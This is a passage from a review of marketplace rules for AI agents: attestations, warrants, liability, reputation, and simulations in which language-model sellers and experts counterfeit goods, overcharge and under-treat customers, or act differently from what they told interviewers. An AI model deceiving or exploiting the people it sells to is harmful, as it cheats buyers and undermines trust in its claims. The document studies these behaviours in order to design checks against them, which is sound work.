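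An operator can discourage switching with unannounced tests. If losing its listing would cost the seller $2,000, switching to save $300 is worth the risk only when the monthly chance of getting caught is below 15%. If the operator sends 20 disguised test contracts each month and suspends any agent that gets fewer than 16 right, it has about a 76% chance each month of catching an agent whose accuracy has fallen from 90% to 70%.

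Each month, it would also have about a 4% chance of suspending an agent that was still 90% accurate. Over a year, that agent would have a 41% chance of at least one wrongful suspension. The operator could avoid most of these suspensions by giving agents a longer test after a bad month instead of suspending them.

### Copies and new identities

Submitting copies of an agent gives a seller more chances to pass, just as retakes do. If an unimproved agent has a 20% chance of passing and each copy's result is independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies gets in is 89%. Copies can also crowd out other sellers. If five copies of one agent fill all five places that a planner sees, the planner has no real choice.

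On Ethereum, 1% of the accounts holding ERC-8004 agents owned 58.5% of those agents. Some had a legitimate reason, since platforms register agents for their customers and then transfer them to those customers. A marketplace operator therefore needs to know who controls duplicate agents as well as how many there are. The MCP Registry's maintainers treat the same server submitted under several names as spam.

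*AgentValve* (2026) instead has agents authorize payments through a network of trust. Adding any number of fake identities to a group doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents have extended to it, so the fakes only divide that trust among themselves.

New identities also let sellers escape a bad record. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub and found that attackers republished the same skill under new names or authors. If a new account costs $1, a bad reputation can cost a seller only that dollar plus whatever it loses while starting again. A marketplace can make starting again more expensive by limiting newcomers to small jobs, but this costs honest newcomers just as much.

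### Making false claims unprofitable

Mittal proposes checks that would be added to the existing protocols, and works out when they would reward honest advertising. He notes that protocol listings omit an agent's success rate, the inputs it struggles with, the evidence for its claims and when those claims expire.

Mittal would add these fields to agents' listings. A summarizer's listing might include its 91% accuracy on a named test, a warning that accuracy falls on documents longer than about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a note that the figures apply to version 3.2 for thirty days. Developers could then openly limit the tasks an agent takes on, and planners could send long contracts to other agents.

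Sellers could also invent these numbers, so buyers need a way to check them. A planner can set its own test tasks, but each planner would have to repeat the work. An attestation lets many planners use one evaluator's result. Mittal wants evaluators to record their attestations in a public log and to publish enough detail for others to rerun the test. They could also post a bond that they lose if a rerun shows they inflated a score. This limits the evaluator's incentive to please the seller that pays it.

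Letting anyone rerun a test conflicts with keeping its questions secret from sellers. An evaluator could publish the questions after using them and write new ones for the next round. But outsiders would then have to rerun the old test on the same version of the agent, which its owner may already have replaced.

In Mittal's design, a change of model also cancels the old evidence, even if the attestation has not expired. This works when the seller reports the change. A seller that doesn't report it could still use a cheaper model under a valid attestation for up to a month with a thirty-day limit, so the operator would still need unannounced tests.

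#### When honesty pays

In the model behind this design, some sellers are reliable and others aren't, and buyers pay more to those they believe are reliable. Let g be the extra profit from looking reliable. If claims are free, every seller makes the strongest claim that buyers believe, so spending money on reliability earns a seller nothing.

Now suppose that earning an attestation costs a reliable seller h and an unreliable one h + c. The extra cost, c, might come from repeated attempts or from penalties when buyers discover the truth. The attestation separates the two kinds of seller when

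h ≤ g and h + c > g

The first part of the condition makes passing worthwhile for reliable sellers, and the second makes it unprofitable for unreliable ones. If passing costs a reliable seller nothing, the condition reduces to c > g, meaning that overclaiming must cost more than it gains.

Suppose looking reliable is worth $10 to a seller, and a reliable seller pays $3 to be tested. The test keeps unreliable sellers out only if getting through would cost them more than $10 in total. An unreliable seller would spend at most $7 on becoming reliable, which is the $10 gain minus the $3 test. If the test cost $8, reliable sellers would still take it, but others would spend at most $2 on improving. An expensive test can therefore sort sellers accurately while leaving them little incentive to improve.

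Reputation can supply part of c. Mittal estimates the future profit that an overclaiming seller stands to lose at roughly

g × p × δ / (1 − δ)

where p is the chance of getting caught in each period and δ is how much the seller values the next period's profit compared with this one's. If p is 0.2 and δ is 0.9, overclaiming costs about 1.8 times what it gains. If δ is 0.5, it costs only 0.2 times as much. A seller that plans to abandon its identity soon has little future profit at stake, so the threat of a bad reputation hardly affects it.

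#### Mittal's simulation

Mittal illustrates the argument with a small simulation in which he sets the accuracy of reliable sellers at 92% and of unreliable ones at 55%. The simulation uses no language model, and he reports no new measurements of real agents, so the results show how his model behaves but can't predict the size of any effect in a real market.

Even so, the simulation is a useful example of how hard it can be to separate improvement from sorting. Half the sellers are reliable at the start, so a planner choosing at random would get a correct answer 73.5% of the time. With the checks in place, 58% of sellers end up reliable and planners mostly avoid the rest, which raises accuracy to about 92%. Only 3 points of that 18.5-point rise come from more sellers being reliable, and the rest comes from business moving to reliable sellers.

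Without the checks, however, almost every seller in the simulation stops investing, and accuracy falls to about 55%. The checks raise accuracy 37 points above that level, and about 21 of those points come from continued investment by sellers who would otherwise have stopped. A before-and-after comparison would miss most of this benefit because it can't show a decline that the gate prevented. Leaving the gate off a randomly chosen group of job categories would reveal that decline.

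#### Chains of agents

The earlier figure of 61% for a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, assumes that the final answer is right only if all three are. Out of 1,000 jobs, about 850 are still correct after the first agent, 85% of those (about 722) after the second, and 85% of those (about 614) after the third:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.61

The figure also depends on the agents' errors being independent. The chain would be right 85% of the time if all three agents failed on the same jobs, and 55% if no two of them ever failed on the same job. Agents built on similar models probably share some mistakes, so a chain of them would be right more often than the independent figure, but a second opinion from one of them would be less useful. If a check after each step caught and corrected half the errors, each step would be right 92.5% of the time, and the chain would be right about 79%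 of the time if the remaining errors were independent.

A developer's reason to improve can also depend on the other agents in the chain. In a three-agent chain, raising one agent's accuracy from 85% to 95% adds 9 percentage points to the chain's accuracy if the other two are each right 95% of the time, but only 2.5 points if they are each right half the time. If buyers pay for correct final answers, a developer has less reason to invest in a good agent when its partners are poor.

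### Mediating the choice of agents

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, argue that marketplaces should influence which agents people deploy before those agents interact. They treat the choice of model and tools as a game, because the best choice for one company depends on what the others choose.

In their main example, two companies use agents to negotiate a contract. Each can use a strong model or a cheap one, and the second company can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool gives the second company a larger share of the deal. These are three of the eight possible outcomes, in arbitrary units of value after costs:

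| Models | Price tool | First company | Second company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | Yes | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both strong | No | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Both cheap | No | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Left alone, the companies end up in the first row. The first company does better with a cheap model whatever the second does, and the second company always does best with a cheap model and the tool. Both companies would be better off in the second row, but each could then gain by switching to a cheap model.

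If the marketplace bans the tool, the two companies move to the third row, which has the highest total value of all eight outcomes. But both still use cheap models, and the second company is slightly worse off than before. A marketplace that wants stronger models would have to pay for them or reward their use, and in this example they would cost more than the value they add.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also apply the idea to records of bargaining between 13 language models, including older versions of Claude and Gemini. They calculate the total payoff when each side chooses the model that is best for it. Restricting both sides to a selected group of Gemini models raises that total by about 11%. Recommending pairs of models and giving vouchers to companies that follow the advice raises it by about 30%. The vouchers cost the marketplace about 10% of the original total.

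No marketplace has tested these policies, and the calculation assumes that companies know the payoffs and respond rationally. A restriction can also leave both sides worse off than no restriction. When Madmon and Tennenholtz left one older Gemini model on the permitted list, both sides could settle on it and end up with this worse result. A marketplace would therefore need reliable results for every pair of models before it intervened. With 13 models on each side, it would have to test 169 pairs, and each new model available to both sides would add at least 27 more.

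## Experiments with AI buyers and sellers

Most of the evidence on how AI sellers respond to marketplace rules comes from simulated markets. Researchers know the true quality of everything sold there, so they can count the mistakes and lies that customers on a real marketplace would miss. They can also rerun the same market with a different rule. But the sellers are language models playing a part, and they may not respond to money as a business would.

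### Warrants between AI agents

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests warrants, which let sellers stake money on their claims, in a market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. In one version, buyers can rely only on sellers' ratings. In the other, sellers can also choose to offer warrants. The researchers ran each version five times, with ten rounds per run.

The platform sets the price according to the quality the seller advertises:

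| Quality | Cost to make | Price | Value to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low | $2 | $3 | $4 |

A seller earns $4 on an honest high-quality sale and $1 on an honest low-quality one. If it sells a low-quality item as high-quality, it earns $6 and the buyer loses $4. A seller that offers a warrant stakes $8 on its claim. A cheated buyer can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the stake, leaving the seller with a $2 loss.

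If buyers challenge a false claim with probability p, a warranted counterfeit earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above 1/4. The threshold is higher for a seller planning a whole round, because its $18 budget pays for nine counterfeits but only four high-quality items. The counterfeits then earn more in total unless buyers challenge about half of them.

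Warrants came with much better results:

| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Counterfeits fell from 13% of sales to 3%, almost entirely because the sellers improved. No bad sellers left the market, since the same ten stayed for the whole run. They could reset their ratings, but they got a fresh budget every round and so couldn't go out of business. Buyers didn't shift to better sellers either, since they bought everything on offer in both versions.

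Trade grew because sellers produced more goods. Judging by production costs, they spent 64% of their budgets in the ratings-only market and 92% in the market with warrants. The researchers suggest that warrants made buyers more confident, but buyers purchased everything on offer in both markets, so their purchases are not evidence of greater confidence.

#### No sign of a lost stake

In the market with warrants, the sellers' reported profit of $1,625.40 equals 364.6 × $4 + 83 × $1 + 14 × $6, so the average counterfeit must have earned the full $6. The buyers' total likewise includes a full $4 loss on every counterfeit. Unless these totals leave out the penalties, no seller lost a stake in any of the five runs.

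The most likely explanation is that sellers cheated only on items without a warrant. Warrants were optional, and buyers also bought items without them, so cheating on those items earned $6 in both markets. According to the paper's appendix, a rational seller would cheat this way when everything sells. The option of a warrant gave such a seller no financial reason to be honest, yet counterfeits fell by more than two thirds.

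The sellers may have expected buyers to avoid goods without warrants, since the sellers' instructions warned that buyers had limited budgets and might not buy everything. Or the extra instructions about warrants, which discuss honest and misleading advertising, may have changed the sellers' behavior on their own. Researchers could test this by keeping the instructions and cutting the stake to one cent.

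Sellers would have a real incentive to be honest if buyers were choosier. If buyers refused every high-quality claim without a warrant and challenged every false one, a cheat with a warrant would lose $2, a cheat without one would sell nothing and lose its production cost, and an honest seller would earn $4. In a market with only ratings, equally suspicious buyers would refuse every high-quality claim, and only low-quality goods would trade, as in Akerlof's theory.

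#### Bad news for sellers

The researchers also ran markets in which sellers could talk to one another, and began each run by posting bad news in their channel:

| Counterfeit sales per run | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants made little difference during the price war. The researchers say this is because a price war reduces the profit from honest work. But the platform still fixed every price, and the message about the price war didn't change anyone's costs or income. The sellers were reacting to being told that profits were falling, which is a reason to doubt that profit was driving their other choices.

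The number of counterfeits in the ratings-only markets also varied widely. It was below 10 in these runs and 45.8 in the main comparison. Sellers listed an average of 131.6 in another set of ratings-only runs, in which the researchers interviewed them about their plans. These differences are larger than the effect of warrants in the main comparison, so the direction of that effect is more believable than its size.

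### Warrants with human buyers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) tested staked claims with 250 human participants over about 5,000 rounds of sales. They report that AI agents deceived people in the market and that staked claims limited the deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* describes the sellers in that experiment as language models and presents its findings as a replication.

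The two experiments may differ more than that suggests. *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), a working paper by the same team, also has 250 participants and about 5,200 rounds, but its sellers are seven bots following fixed scripts. One always sells good products and warrants them, one always cheats, and another is honest until the last round. If both papers describe the same experiment, the sellers were not language models. Scripted sellers can't improve in response to a new rule, so a market like this can mainly show sorting.

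The study does show sorting. Half the participants bought from the bots in a market with ratings alone, and the other half in a market that also had warrants. Holding ratings equal, the average listing in the ratings-only market sold about 0.37 units a round. In the market with warrants, warranted listings sold 0.49 and unwarranted ones 0.19. People preferred sellers who had something to lose, a choice the GPT-4o buyers never had to make.

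However, participation fell with warrants. Total sales were 11.4% lower, and buyers ended up worse off. The researchers set the price of a warranted product at $12 instead of $10 without giving buyers more money, so anyone who bought only warranted products could afford a sixth fewer. Some buyers also paid to challenge claims that were true. A real marketplace might have a smaller price difference or none, so the experiment can't predict its sales. The paper also reports that false claims became less common, but according to a note left in the draft, this result still needs statistical testing.

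### Experts whose customers can't judge the work

Buyers in both warrant experiments learned a product's true quality as soon as they bought it, whereas the customer in the contract review never learned it. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* comes closer to the contract review, with four AI experts competing for four AI customers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each customer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A full treatment costs the expert $6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs $2 and solves only the small problem. The customer gains $10, minus the price, if the treatment works. A customer who stays out of the market receives $1.60.

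An expert can under-treat, by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, or overcharge, by billing the cheap treatment as a full one. The researchers compared three sets of rules:

- With no rule, experts can do either.
- With verifiable treatment, customers can see which treatment they received, so experts can't overcharge but can still under-treat.
- With liability, experts must solve the problem but can still overcharge.

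The experiments included 50 simulated one-round markets for each combination of rule and instructions to the experts. They also included 15 simulated markets of 16 rounds for each combination without liability, with and without reputation.

#### Customers returned but the cheating continued

In the one-round markets with no rule, experts without a stated goal priced the cheap treatment at about $5 and the full one at about $8. They planned to under-treat and overcharge everyone, and no customer came.

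Participation recovered over 16 rounds as experts cut their prices. By the fourth round, almost every customer facing self-interested experts had entered the market. But these experts still planned to under-treat nearly every customer with a big problem. An operator who saw only the number of trades would miss this and think the market's problems were solved.

In this experiment, reputation meant that customers could recognize experts they had used before, and its effects were mixed. With no rule in place, reputation lowered customers' total income over 16 rounds from $160 to $55 when experts were self-interested, which was less than the $102 customers could have made by staying out of the market. When experts had no stated goal, it raised customers' income from $103 to $184.

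These income figures may partly reflect luck. If every expert gives the cheap treatment, the whole market can earn at most $12 a round on average. Without reputation, the self-interested experts and their customers earned about $15 even though the reported under-treatment rate was 100%, perhaps because the customers had fewer big problems than expected. Cheating rates are probably a better guide to the effect of reputation.

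The researchers also compared the AI experts with people in an earlier experiment that had almost the same rules. These are the figures for AI experts without a stated goal:

| Rule | Human customers who bought | Under-treatment by people | AI customers who bought | Under-treatment by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 77% | Over 99% |
| Reputation | 85% | 64% | 88% | 87% |
| Verifiable treatment | 88% | 53% | Over 98% | 100% |
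| Both | 93% | 36% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Both rules brought in more customers, whether the market consisted of people or AI agents. They also made the human experts more honest, and together they halved the rate of under-treatment. The AI experts hardly changed their behavior, though they responded modestly to reputation on its own. A rule that has improved human sellers may therefore only increase participation when the sellers are AI agents.

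Telling experts to care only about fairness reduced under-treatment far more than either rule did. In the market with neither rule, under-treatment fell to about 2%. A marketplace can't rely on this because it doesn't write its sellers' instructions.

#### Buyers who look only at price

The AI customers seem to have chosen mainly by price. The one-round markets with verifiable treatment illustrate this well, because the prices there reveal when an expert has a reason to cheat:

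| Average prices set by | Cheap treatment | Full treatment | Expert's profit on each | Customers who came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested experts | $5 | $9 | $3 and $3 | None |
| Experts with no stated goal | $4 | $7 | $2 and $1 | All |

At the first pair of prices, an expert earns the same from either treatment, so it has nothing to gain by cheating. If the expert treats honestly, a customer gains $3 on average, which is the $10 benefit minus an average price of $7. At the second pair, the cheap treatment is more profitable, so the expert has reason to give it to everyone. A customer then pays $4 for an even chance of a $10 benefit and gains $1 on average, which is less than the $1.60 they would get by staying out.

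The customers all avoided the first group of experts, perhaps rightly, because that group planned to cheat even though it had nothing to gain. They went instead to the second group, which they were wrong to trust.

Buyers like these give sellers no reason to improve. Treating a big problem properly costs an expert $4 more than under-treating it, and an honest expert has to recover that money through higher prices, which drive price-conscious customers away. Passing a test is worth almost nothing to a seller with such buyers, so even a perfectly accurate test can't make effort profitable.

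The operator of such a marketplace would have to exclude sellers that fail the test, rank them lower in search results or fine them, rather than rely on a badge.

#### Liability

Liability brought every customer into the one-round market and eliminated under-treatment. This was partly by design, since the simulation didn't allow an expert to leave a problem unsolved. The result shows what would happen if liability worked perfectly, but not whether the threat of paying damages would make an AI seller more careful.

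Experts without a fairness or efficiency goal still overcharged when they could. They priced both treatments at about $8, which left the customer with $2, just above the $1.60 a customer got by staying out. Liability therefore improved the work and increased participation, but the experts kept much of the benefit.

A real marketplace would need someone to notice the failure and prove it, so liability depends on detection just as warrants do.

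### Buyers who take the first offer

Buyers can also reward the wrong thing. In *Magentic Marketplace*, AI buyers order from AI agents that represent restaurants or contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order satisfies a customer only if it includes every item and amenity requested. The researchers ran each experiment five times with several models from 2024 and 2025.

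All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, which gave fast sellers an advantage of 10 to 30 times. If the first of two equally good restaurants to answer is ten times as likely to win an order, it gets ten of every 11 orders. A restaurant that takes time to check whether it has outdoor seating could lose most of its business. Sellers in such a market have little reason to improve anything except their response time.

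When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better choices.

Buyers did much better when the marketplace gave each of them the three businesses that best matched its request, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash coming close to the best possible result. The researchers had fixed every business's menu, prices and amenities in advance, so the improvement came purely from sorting.

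When buyers tend to take the first offer, fast sellers have an advantage. A marketplace could reduce it by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them in random order. Sellers would still need a reason to improve, so the marketplace could give those with better results a higher chance of appearing first.

### Workers who can train

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) lets sellers invest in a lasting skill. In each round of its simulated labor market, an AI worker either bids for jobs or trains, giving up the chance to earn income that round. Each round of training closes a tenth of the gap between the worker's skill and perfection, so a worker with a skill of 0.50 reaches 0.55 after one round and about 0.83 after ten.

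Clients in the main experiments follow a formula that weights reputation at 0.6 and price at 0.4, with some randomness added. Workers receive the price they bid however well they do the job, so better work benefits them only by raising their reputation.

Eight language models competed in this market for 100 rounds, with results averaged over ten runs. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the business, 15%, while training in only 2.9% of rounds. It did so by bidding low, with winning bids averaging 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash trained in 13% of rounds and won 10.9% of the business. The models also differed in other ways, but the most successful one didn't need much training to win its share.

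Chiu and colleagues then switched clients to performance pay, under which a worker whose result scores 0.6 receives 60% of its bid. The average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66, and it rose in every version of the market the researchers tried, with five runs of each. Training also increased on average, but less consistently.

Performance pay therefore probably produced some improvement, though it's hard to say how much of the clients' gain came from training. Some may have come from sorting, with workers choosing jobs that suited them better. If the measure of benefit counts what clients actually paid, part of the gain was automatic, because clients paid less for poor work.

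Workers trained less when the marketplace published the previous round's winning prices. They also undercut one another, and in the later rounds the average winning bid was 61% of the client's budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. A marketplace that publishes winning prices to help buyers may therefore weaken sellers' reason to improve.

The researchers also varied the weight clients gave to price. As it rose from 0.1 to 0.9, workers with a more detailed planning prompt cut their bids from 93% of the budget to 62%. When clients gave more weight to reputation, these workers invested more in skill. AI sellers can therefore respond to what buyers reward, but the GPT-5.1 customers who looked only at price rewarded low prices instead of quality.

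The workers with the planning prompt also trained more when jobs became scarce, in 25% of rounds compared with 9% in normal times. A worker that trains gives up the income it could have earned that round, so it loses the least when there is little work. A marketplace could therefore schedule longer tests and repairs for quiet periods.

Sorting is more powerful in AI markets than in human ones because an AI worker can do many jobs at once, while a plumber, for example, can take only a limited number. The best-rated AI worker can therefore take most of the business. Simulations with workers that bid at random measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets an equal share and close to 1 when one worker gets everything. It was 0.70 with a single type of job and 0.24 with 64 types, because different workers could then build reputations for different skills.

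### Whether the results are about incentives

In *When Guardrails Look Effective*, Zhu and Chang (2026) simulated an AI seller negotiating a hotel booking with an AI buyer, and found that most of their encouraging initial result came from how they had built the simulation. One marketplace rule stopped the seller from using questions about the buyer's budget and alternatives, and another stopped it from forcing optional extras into the basic package.

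At first, the two rules together seemed to create large benefits for all three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model they tested. But sellers under the rules also used a different offer form, and their buyers had a better procedure for choosing extras. When Zhu and Chang gave everyone the same form and procedure, most of the benefit disappeared:

| Model size (parameters) | Original gain from the rules | Gain with the same form and procedure |
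|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | +87.4 | +7.2 |
| 3 billion | +35.0 | −13.9 |
| 14 billion | +28.8 | +23.8 |

Each result came from only one conversation per buyer under each set of rules. To check whether the remaining gains were reliable, the researchers retested the four buyers who had apparently gained the most with the largest model, an average of 229 each. In three new conversations for each buyer with and without the rules, the average gain fell to 38, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 34 to a gain of 109.

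They also questioned whether sellers were pursuing profit at all. A seller told to be compliant made an average profit of 26, one told to be self-interested made 58, and one under stronger pressure to make a profit made only 34. The test covered three buyers with two conversations each, so it doesn't prove that stronger instructions backfire, but it does mean researchers can't assume an agent maximizes profit just because they told it to be self-interested.

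For comparison, Zhu and Chang wrote a simple seller program that always chose the most profitable offer. With that seller, the two rules made buyers 44 better off and the seller 68.5 worse off, for a total loss of 24.5. With another program that forced unwanted extras on buyers, the rules again made buyers 44 better off, but the total was a gain of 18.7. Measured only by the benefit to buyers, the rules would have looked equally successful in both cases.

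The researchers used small, fairly old models, with the same model on both sides of each negotiation. They conclude only that a simulation must pass four tests before anyone uses it to judge a marketplace rule, not that such rules fail. The sellers must respond to incentives as the researchers assume. Nothing except the rule may differ between the markets. The result must hold up when repeated, and the researchers must count the gains and losses on both sides.

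Here is how the experiments that tested changes in market rules seem to do:

| Experiment | Sellers respond to incentives | Only the rule differs | Holds up when repeated | Counts both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants with AI buyers | Doubtful | Doubtful | Direction only | Yes |
| Warrants with human buyers | Scripted | No, prices differ too | Large sample, one design | Yes |
| Experts and customers | Partly | Doubtful for reputation | Cheating yes, income doubtful | Yes |
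| Workers who can train | Mostly | Mostly | Yes for client benefit | Partly |

The GPT-4o sellers in the first experiment fell far short of maximizing profit. A seller that listed nine counterfeits in a round would have made $54 if they all sold, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality items. Ten sellers over ten rounds could have listed 900 counterfeits, but in the main ratings-only runs they listed 46. The sellers' statements were also a poor guide to their behavior. Every seller the researchers interviewed said it would switch to low quality in a final round, yet after the first round, total low-quality output in the main runs stayed at about 10 to 13 items a round, out of a possible 90.

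A real seller may search much harder for profit, and the same warrants might then achieve nothing unless buyers learned to refuse unwarranted claims.

The GPT-5.1 experts did change their behavior with their instructions, and those told to be fair cheated far less. But in the one-round markets without liability, the self-interested experts charged so much that no customers came and they earned nothing. The effect of reputation is also hard to isolate, because experts with reputations kept the same place in the customer's list for all 16 rounds, while the others changed places every round. If customers tended to choose the expert listed first, position could explain some of the apparent effect of reputation.

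The labor market does better on the first test. Workers lowered their bids when clients cared more about price and trained more when there was little work to lose, as a business would. The gain from performance pay also held when the researchers changed the formulas for choosing workers, updating reputations and learning skills. However, the researchers set how quickly training works, so the experiment can show whether agents choose to invest but not how much a real developer could improve an agent for the same money.

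Differences between models are another reason for caution. In the restaurant market, the same increase in search results barely reduced customers' gains with one model but cut them by nearly two thirds with another. Sellers on a real marketplace will mostly use newer models than any of these. The code for the AI warrant, expert and restaurant markets is public, so an operator could rerun the experiments with the models its own buyers and sellers use. It would be worth adding a few sellers programmed to maximize profit, since a rule may work only on sellers that are reluctant to cheat.
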